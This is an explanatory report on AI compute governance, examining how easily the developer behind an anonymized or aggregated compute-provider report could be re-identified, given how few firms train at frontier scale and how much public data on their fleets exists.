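# Re-identification risk when only a handful of firms train at frontier scale

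## What compute reports contain and who might read them

Re-identification means working out which person or firm is behind a record after the name has been removed. The term comes from research on medical and census data, where a birth date, sex and postcode are often enough to identify one patient in a city. The same problem arises in AI governance, where the records are about companies. Governments want to know who is training the largest AI models, and one way to find out is to ask the businesses that rent out the computers. Because developers tend to treat the details of their computer use as a trade secret, proposals for such reporting often promise to replace customers' names with codes or to release only totals. How well this hides a developer's identity depends on how many firms could have produced the record, and only a few firms train the largest models.

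### Training compute and the companies that rent it out

A developer trains a large AI model by passing huge amounts of text and images through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly making small corrections to those numbers. Each correction requires arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard chip for this work, has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, but a real training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would need about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP. Newer chips are faster, so analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total rated speed.

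Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, so training compute is a rough guide to where the most powerful systems will appear. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that the amount used has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, far outpacing any fall in hardware prices. Most developers cannot afford to build data centers for work on that scale, so they rent from compute providers, companies such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle that hire out AI chips or data-center capacity. Compute appeals to regulators because chips are physical, countable and concentrated among a few companies, and because one provider typically serves several developers.

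The provider also already knows what type of chip the customer ordered, how many, how the network connects them and which building they are in. It bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate total compute by multiplying chip-hours by chip speed. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that such non-confidential information would probably let a provider tell a training run from inference (running a finished model for its users) and measure the compute that a large job consumed. Without access to code and data, a provider could not check what the customer trained on or whether it tested the model for some dangerous ability.

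A provider report is a record of a customer's compute use that a provider sends to an authority. Without looking inside the customer's work, the provider could report the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, their location, the dates and the total compute. A provider that calculated total compute by multiplying billed hours by the chips' rated speed would overstate a run at 40 percent efficiency by a factor of two and a half, unless it also measured how heavily the chips were used.

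### Where the idea came from

Banks must verify who their customers are before serving them, a requirement known as know-your-customer, or KYC. Brad Smith of Microsoft had called for something similar in AI before Egan and Heim worked out a detailed scheme for the US government. Their scheme applies above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. They suggested setting it at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time, which would have covered only a handful of models.

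A provider whose customer came near the threshold would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the firm), the suggested list includes birth dates, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would also note the broad purpose of the work, watch for use that did not fit it, and keep records. It would report only customers that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. One risk factor that Egan and Heim proposed is a request for significantly more compute than developers typically use for cutting-edge models. A lawful firm can fit that description because it is ahead of everyone else, and such a firm is also among the easiest to recognize.

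Egan and Heim discussed privacy repeatedly in their paper, nearly always in relation to the contents of the customer's work. Providers would rely on chip-hours and the type of cluster ordered, and would not need to see the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim noted that some cloud companies sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see either. They expected industry to strongly resist any rule that weakened such arrangements, and cited the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple. The purpose of the scheme was to establish the customer's identity, so identity was never something to hide from the authorities.

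In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and six co-authors widened the idea by proposing four roles for providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and in some cases cutting off customers who break the rules. They distinguished reporting from record keeping. They thought that in many cases the provider should hold the information itself and hand it over only when existing law requires it, though a regulator might require an up-front report for a large training run.

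The reasons given for keeping compute records differ in whether they require firms to be identifiable. One reason is general visibility. "Aggregated and anonymized" usage data would help governments see how compute is spread across a country and who has too little, without naming firms. The other two reasons are to link usage to real-world actors and to trace responsibility after an incident, and both require that somebody be able to identify the firm from the record.

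Heim and colleagues granted that reporting duties carry a risk of misuse or government overreach, but expected the focus on frontier AI to ease the legal difficulties. The customers in question are a limited number of corporations, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect natural persons and usually constrain data about companies much less. This legal argument is reasonable, but the small number of customers also makes it easier to work out which one an anonymized report describes.

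### One report in three forms

Suppose an invented developer, Alder AI, rents 100,000 H100s in western Texas for three months. At 40 percent of rated speed the run comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Two smaller customers of the same provider each use 20,000 chips over the same period. The provider could report Alder's run in any of these ways:

| | Named | Coded | Merged into a total |
|---|---|---|---|
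| Customer | Alder AI | Customer K-417 | 3 customers |
| Chips | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 H100 | 140,000 H100 |
| Place | Western Texas | Western Texas | United States |
| Dates | February 1 to April 30, 2026 | February 1 to April 30, 2026 | First half of 2026 |
| Total compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The coded version uses pseudonymization, which replaces the name with a code and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Someone, perhaps the provider or an office within the authority, keeps a key that links the code to the name. The merged version uses aggregation, the publication of totals or averages over several firms instead of single records. The provider also chose to make the place and dates less precise, though it could have published the total for western Texas alone, for those exact three months.

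Re-identification occurs when a reader without the key concludes that K-417 is Alder. The reader starts with a candidate set, the firms that could plausibly be behind the report (the privacy literature calls this an anonymity set), and eliminates those that do not fit. This requires outside information, meaning facts from sources other than the report, such as a securities filing, building permit, press release or satellite image. The candidate set is smallest at frontier scale, the amount of compute that the few largest developers use at a given time.

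Matching a firm to its code can also reveal new facts about the firm, which is called attribute disclosure. A competitor who already knew that Alder was renting in Texas gains little from recognizing the firm, but does learn the size of the training run and the day it ended. For a company preparing to launch a product, such disclosure often costs more than being identified.

### The readers

How much a code or a total protects depends on who is holding the document.

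The intended reader of a compute report is the authority that receives it. Under a know-your-customer scheme, the authority gets the developer's name, so there is nothing to re-identify. If lawmakers chose coded reports, the authority would still be better placed than most readers to identify the developers, because it probably holds named filings from them under other laws. The risk to a developer is that the authority might use the data for another purpose, such as an antitrust case or a dispute over a government contract.

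An insider or a thief might read the report without permission. Replacing the customer's name with a code can protect against both, provided that the key is kept in a different system under different people's control, so that a thief can't take the two together. The sort of file that Egan and Heim outlined would be worth stealing just for the home addresses and identity numbers in it. A code may not hide the customer from an employee of the compute provider, who may know the name from the invoices.

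A rival AI developer would read a report with expert knowledge of what chips cost, how long deliveries take, which sites have spare power, and which competitors bid against it for the same capacity. Sometimes the rival wouldn't need a leak, because it would have written the report itself. Anthropic, for example, rents computing capacity from Google, which trains competing models, so Google would be writing the report about Anthropic. Egan and Heim's proposed scheme would also have providers share information with one another, "while preserving privacy", to catch customers who split a large job among several providers to stay under the threshold. Several of those providers are AI developers too, so this sharing would give rivals another channel for information. Egan and Heim recognized that US antitrust law might restrict such exchanges and asked the government for guidance.

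A foreign intelligence service may care less about which firm is training a model than about where the training happens. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers and operators, describes US data centers as distinctively attractive targets for foreign adversaries because they concentrate sensitive data, house export-controlled chips and depend on control systems that an attacker could manipulate. An intelligence service could use a coded report that pairs a location with a very large run to decide where to look, regardless of which firm is the tenant. Intelligence services can also wait, and they can act on guesses too uncertain for a journalist to print.

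The public sees only what somebody publishes. Most people have no interest in chip counts, but investors, reporters and people who live beside the site do. Rival firms and intelligence services can also read anything that is published. Publication is irreversible, which matters because a total that looks harmless in June may identify a firm in September, after that firm has announced a model or filed its accounts.

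### The duties in force in late 2026

The EU's AI Act puts the reporting duty on the developer, which it calls the "provider" (a term that here does not mean the cloud company). A general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities, and so as posing systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after it becomes clear that it will. The notification identifies the firm. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while respecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The list need not match the models above 10^25 FLOP exactly, because developers can contest the classification and the Commission can designate models on other grounds. But it comes close, and anyone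 trying to identify the firm behind a coded report could start from it.

The United States drafted a rule that would have required cloud companies themselves to report some training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called on US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when such a customer trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed the rule in January 2024. The draft asked for the foreign customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the model of chip, nearly the same information as in the named column of the table above. It did not cover US customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule. This removed the legal basis for the training reports, but the identity checks also rested on an earlier order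 from January 2021.

Export law did not cover rented compute until very recently. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. A data center could therefore rent chips to a company without a license, even if shipping them to that company's country required one.

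The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, if they know that it will supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, China among them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The Bureau's own announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as keeping firms from circumventing the limits on chip shipments through data centers in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current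 term for AI.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's reading, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data center or across several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent efficiency, a cluster of that size would need more than a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore applies to Chinese customers far below frontier scale, but not to a US developer that rents 100,000 chips in Texas.

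The rule affects US developers when they buy chips for use abroad. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license too, and buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt only if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership, and they can't trace the ownership of a customer they know only by a code such as K-417. The Bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as points for industry to contest.

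Coded and aggregate reporting of customers' training runs has so far only been proposed. Neither the EU nor the United States has a rule in force under which compute providers send these records to an authority without names, or combine them into totals for publication. Evidence on how well either method would hide a firm's identity therefore has to come from calculations and from deals in which suppliers withheld a customer's name for commercial reasons.

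## How many firms could be behind a frontier-scale report

A reader trying to identify the firm behind a coded report needs to know which firms had enough chips for the work. For the largest runs, about five US developers are candidates. If the developer must have rented its chips from another company, there are often only two or three. The number is larger when the reporting threshold is low or when developers train large models without announcing them.

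### The developers with the most capacity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that each of five developers was using in December 2025, whether for research, training or running finished models. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that works from company disclosures, financial filings and its own studies of data centers.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
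|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

The ranges are wide enough to change the number of firms that could be behind a report. Suppose a report gave one developer's entire fleet as 1.3 million H100e in December 2025. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had that much according to the median estimates, but the ranges mean Anthropic and Meta could have had it too. Of the five firms, a reader could rule out only SpaceXAI with much confidence. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide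 their chips between the AI lab, cloud customers and other work.

A single training run needs only part of a firm's fleet, so more firms could be behind it. The 100,000 H100s that Alder AI, the invented developer, has in Texas would have been about 6 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Two years earlier, OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100e in total, and a 100,000-chip job was exceptional. By December 2025, even SpaceXAI could have run six such jobs at once.

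The table is now a year old, and the fleets have grown a great deal. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-center power by the end of this year. With more efficient chips, that suggests about four times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months before. But the top developers have changed less, and Epoch AI judged in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that these five had the most compute in 2025 and 2026.

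### Models and developers above a threshold

Another way to count candidates is to see which firms have already trained models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which EU duties begin, and has identified 22 more that might have.

The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies account for more than half. The others are Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and three Chinese firms: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Anonymity depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models, because eight coded reports on OpenAI's eight models would have only one firm behind them.

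Two models on the list are above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, and its likely range extends down to 5 × 10^25. In September 2026, Epoch AI still reported Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three models from two developers.

These counts are almost certainly too low for late 2026. The list of 33 ends around mid-2025, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had limited data since early 2025 on the training compute of closed frontier models (those not released for download). Developers can also train models without announcing them.

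The hardware requirements give a better idea of who could be behind a report today. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes 100 days as the length of a recent frontier training run. About 2,900 H100s running at 40 percent efficiency could perform 10^25 FLOP in that time. At the $24,000 to $48,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed, including servers and networking, such a cluster would cost roughly $70 million to $140 million. A great many companies could afford to buy or rent one. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s, worth $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, and one the size of Grok 4 would take about 145,000. So a coded report of a 10^25 run could plausibly have come from any of dozens of firms, even though only 12 appear on the public list. Most of those firms would be ruled out if the run were as large as Grok 4.

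In September 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated that "between zero and 15 companies", all of them well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the reporting thresholds in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster rated above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It was based on the same since-revoked executive order as the draft rule for cloud companies. Even a group of 15 firms would offer little anonymity, and the estimate covered every company above the thresholds, including firms far smaller than the leaders.

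### Renting and owning

A developer appears in another company's customer records only if it rents computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mainly use their parent companies' chips, and SpaceXAI mainly uses Colossus 1 and 2, its group's data centers in Memphis. If a reporting rule covered only outside customers, most training by these last three developers would not appear in provider reports. If the rule also covered in-house work, replacing the customer's name with a code would do little to hide the developer, because a report from Google about a very large internal job would identify Google DeepMind.

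OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the most likely firms behind the largest customer records, and the provider's name is sometimes enough to tell which of the two it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) described OpenAI's compute as coming primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's as coming from Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using around 500,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus in Indiana. A reader who saw an Amazon customer record of that size could have inferred that the customer was Anthropic, even with the name removed.

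The division has become less clear as both companies look for more capacity. Epoch AI and its later pages mention these deals:

| Provider | Frontier developers that rent from it |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic; OpenAI, which signed in February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI; Meta; Anthropic, which signed in April 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic; OpenAI; Meta |
| Oracle | OpenAI; Meta |
| SpaceX | Anthropic; Google |

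SpaceX rents out data centers that it built to train its own models. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but also rents from SpaceX. Meta owns compute too, and now rents more on a large scale through cloud deals that began in late 2025.

Each new deal adds a firm that could be behind that provider's reports. The table is surely incomplete, but no provider in it has more than three of the five developers as known customers. A large record from SpaceX could belong to either of two firms, or to only one if it covered all of Colossus 1.

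### Fixed and moving thresholds

A threshold fixed in FLOP covers more developers each year, because budgets grow and chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that matches the world's largest today will use a fifth as much compute as the largest run a year from now, and a twenty-fifth as much as the largest in two years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. During 2024, developers announced about two such models a month, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

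In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then used the historical pattern to estimate the number of smaller runs. The 2030 figure is very uncertain, with 61 models in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes, forecasting 7 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026.

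So far only three models at 10^26 are publicly known, fewer than the 7 or 10 that the two forecasts expected by about the start of this year. One explanation is that developers did fewer enormous runs than the trend implied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long, expensive runs. The other is that the models exist but nobody outside knows how much compute they took. Public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. The forecast has done better at 10^25. Kumar and Manning expected 45 models by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had already found 33 by the middle of that year.

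Both forecasts count models rather than developers. Epoch AI's list has 33 models from 12 developers. At that ratio, 30 models would mean about 11 developers, and 200 would mean about 70. The ratio could easily change, and Epoch AI said the number of developers still needed forecasting.

Having 70 developers above the threshold would protect a smaller firm's anonymity much more than a leading firm's. If a coded report showed only that a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, any of the 70 could be behind it. But a report that included chip-hours, as Egan and Heim envisaged, would also reveal roughly how large the run was. If the run was fifty times the threshold, only a few firms could be behind the report, no matter how many others had crossed the threshold.

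A regulator can also define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example as any run within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Kumar and Manning expected such a rule to capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little change over the period. At the same ratio of models to developers, those models would come from five or six firms, close to the number in the capacity table. Narrowing the band to a factor of about three would leave 6 to 8 models.

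The count stays level because it depends on how unevenly developers divide the world's training compute, not on how fast the total grows. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, while if it uses 5 percent, up to 20 can. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model's share was 46 percent in 2020 and about 10 percent in 2024. They assumed that more developers would join the frontier, and still gave a range of roughly 6 to 35 models a year. They noted that a steady number might help a regulator plan its staffing. It also means that the set of firms that could be behind a report never gets much larger.

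### Candidates missing from the public lists

The five-developer table covers only US companies. Epoch AI says that leading Chinese labs also belong at the frontier in principle, and that they are missing largely because its research has not yet covered them. However, they have far less known hardware than the US developers. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 20 million H100e have been sold worldwide, so their share is a little over 1 million H100e, less than the median estimate for Anthropic alone.

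That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That many chips would not close the gap with the United States, but 100,000 H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 run in about a month. A Western provider's report would be unlikely to cover smuggled chips inside China, but it would cover rented chips, so several Chinese developers could be candidates for a coded report from a data center in Malaysia. The export rule of November 2026 should reduce the number of Chinese candidates over time.

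Some US programs are also hard to see. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's internal frontier work, and either could now have a lot of compute. Both companies own large data centers, so their programs would more often be candidates for an in-house report than for a report on an outside customer.

Compute capacity alone can't rule out every firm outside the table. The five developers listed there probably used less than half of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller language-model companies, recommender systems, biology, video generation and other uses. Most of those users had no reason to assemble 145,000 H100s for one job, but one of them could have rented 29,000 H100s for a few months and crossed 10^26 FLOP without appearing on any public list.

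## The public information that points to a firm

Much information about AI developers' compute is public, including how much they have, where the chips are and who supplies them. Companies announce capacity to impress investors, and securities law requires them to disclose large obligations when they sell shares. AI data centers also need permits and have cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. These sources vary widely in how precise they are and how soon they appear.

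### Announcements and contracts

Companies usually describe the size of their fleets by the electrical power the equipment draws, in gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains the methods behind the five-developer estimates, gives OpenAI's own totals as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the 2025 figure could be off by 50 megawatts (MW), or roughly 45,000 H100e. OpenAI also left unclear whether the figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling.

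Many announcements concern capacity that doesn't exist yet. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon and another 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Anthropic had perhaps 1.4 GW running at the end of 2025, so a reader who mistook the announced capacity for current capacity would overestimate the company's fleet several times over.

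Contract terms are often more specific. SpaceX's deal with Google covers 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month from October 2026. Delivery can lag behind the contract, though. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, which runs to the end of 2031, comes to about $2.3 billion a year at full rate, but Epoch AI inferred from CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 that Meta was then paying at most $800 million a year. Contracts can also end early. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can end Anthropic's two SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, the first from January 2027 and the second from March.

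### Accounts and press reports

Securities filings are the most reliable source on spending, but they are in dollars and come out well after the events. To prepare for selling shares to the public, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. The accounts in it ran only to June 30, so the newest figures were almost four months old. An amendment a week later added the third quarter.

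The filing also named Anthropic's suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three main ones and describes a series of SpaceX deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers who also compete with it might "gain insight" into its compute needs and use that in their strategies. It is also starting to lease chips directly and house them in dedicated data centers that other companies run for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the prospectus names one of these companies, Fluidstack, and that the first of the facilities opened this year.

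Filings sometimes omit the figure for the date an analyst needs. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of computing capacity as of March 31, 2026, but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore used satellite images, which suggested that the second phase of Colossus 2 had not started up in January.

Press reports of spending appear sooner than filings but rely on sources that readers can't check. For Anthropic, they have proved fairly accurate. The Information, a technology news site, put the company's 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion. Anthropic later disclosed that compute and infrastructure had cost 160 percent of its revenue that year, or $7.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Reporters also learned that it planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the filing showed $5.6 billion. A rival using these reports would have had the numbers months earlier, with an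 error of about 7 percent at most.

### OpenAI's capacity by two routes

Epoch AI used figures like these to make two estimates of how many chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, one based on electrical power and the other on money.

The power-based estimate starts from OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW. Epoch AI gave a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power, the peak draw of servers and networking equipment. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI also allowed for rounding and possible miscounting by OpenAI, and arrived at a median of 1,950 MW.

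The next step is to work out which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mainly Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so the chips added in one year are still there the next. Epoch AI assumed that each year's additions resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay of about three months for installation. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. One megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, and about 1,210 if they are GB200s. At 1.9 GW, the total would be 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's mix averages roughly 890 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.74 million.

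The estimate based on spending starts from reports that OpenAI paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI was renting far more chips in December than in January, so Epoch AI estimated the fleet on December 31 from the rate of spending at the end of the year rather than from the yearly total. If spending grew smoothly between the two totals, that rate was about $24 billion a year. A chip rented around the clock is billed for 8,760 hours a year, so dividing the annual rate by 8,760 and then by the hourly price gives the number of chips. Epoch AI used rental prices from the time and got 1.64 million H100e, which at $24 billion a year implies a price of about $1.70 an hour. At the same price, the 2025 total would give only 1.1 million.

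| Date | From power (90% range) | From spending (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two medians for 2025 are about 6 percent apart. This agreement matters because an error in one estimate would not usually produce a matching error in the other. The power estimate would be off if Epoch AI had misread the gigawatts or guessed the wrong mix of chips, while the spending estimate would be off if it had the wrong prices or growth path. The comparison also helps to settle what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. If OpenAI meant the power for whole buildings, the power estimate would be just over 1 million H100e, which is below the range estimated from spending.

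The two estimates probably agree so closely partly by luck. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate was about a third higher than the power estimate. The ranges for 2025 are also wide, so an outsider can know OpenAI's total to within perhaps 30 percent. Neither method settles whether to count the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could have raised the total by as much as a quarter. Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, after OpenAI had added another nine months of chips.

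### Anthropic's capacity

Epoch AI had to start its estimate of Anthropic's data-center capacity from a competitor's figure. OpenAI wrote in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had a reason to guess low, because it was promoting its lead in compute to those investors, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

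Anthropic's mix of chips is also harder to guess. It rents Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Trainium2 delivers about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with roughly 980 for the other two. Epoch AI assumed that Trainium2 used about half the power and estimated a total of 1.19 million H100e, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The assumed mix makes little difference, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent would lower the estimate by only 15 percent.

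The spending evidence fits less well here. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of OpenAI's bill. That would have paid for about 720,000 H100e at the end of December, allowing for growth during the year and assuming the $1.70 an hour implied for OpenAI. Anthropic would have needed a price close to $1 an hour to have 1.19 million. Epoch AI suggested that Amazon's and Google's chips may be cheaper to rent, that much of the capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that the two companies' accounts may not be comparable. Cheaper chips surely explain some of the gap, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

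The Indiana campus provides a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Amazon built it as part of Project Rainier, a group of data centers for Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had around 200,000 H100e that Anthropic was probably using, though it may not have been the only tenant. The two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2, before counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. A total above 1 million H100e is therefore plausible, even though the spending seems low.

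This year the spending figures come from Anthropic itself. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculated that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. For three months, $9.9 billion would rent between 2.6 and 4.4 million H100e at $1.03 to $1.70 per H100e-hour, the prices implied for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

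That range is probably too high. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing, noted that $5 billion of the quarter's spending went to short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year agreements. SpaceX's deal with Google gives some idea of current prices. If the deal's 110,000 chips are Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's $5 billion would have rented only 500,000 H100e, and its whole fleet would have been between 1.8 and 2.7 million H100e. Public accounts can thus show a firm's spending to within about a percent but leave its chip count uncertain by half.

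Anthropic's future commitments are even harder to convert. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reached as much as $750 billion from the same document. After the filing's first amendment, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported $895.4 billion. Global Data Center Hub attributed the early disagreement to the filing's categories, which overlap and cover different kinds of obligation. The schedule of payments is more useful to an outsider. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30. Most of the commitments are for computing, so competitors can already see that Anthropic plans to spend far more next year than the roughly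 $40 billion implied by the third quarter.

### Permits and satellite images

A filing describes a company's whole fleet, but permits and images show what is at a particular address. A provider report that gives a location is much easier to match if an outsider already knows how many chips are there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the institute's database of AI data centers, which relies mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements.

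Permits are often the earliest evidence of a site's size. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and the operator normally needs an air-quality permit before installing them because they pollute. The application lists the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often buy enough to run the whole site at its peak, so the total helps indicate how much power the chips will draw, though at the largest sites the backup capacity is increasingly well below the peak. Applications can also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. But builders change their plans after filing, and some local governments don't put permits online.

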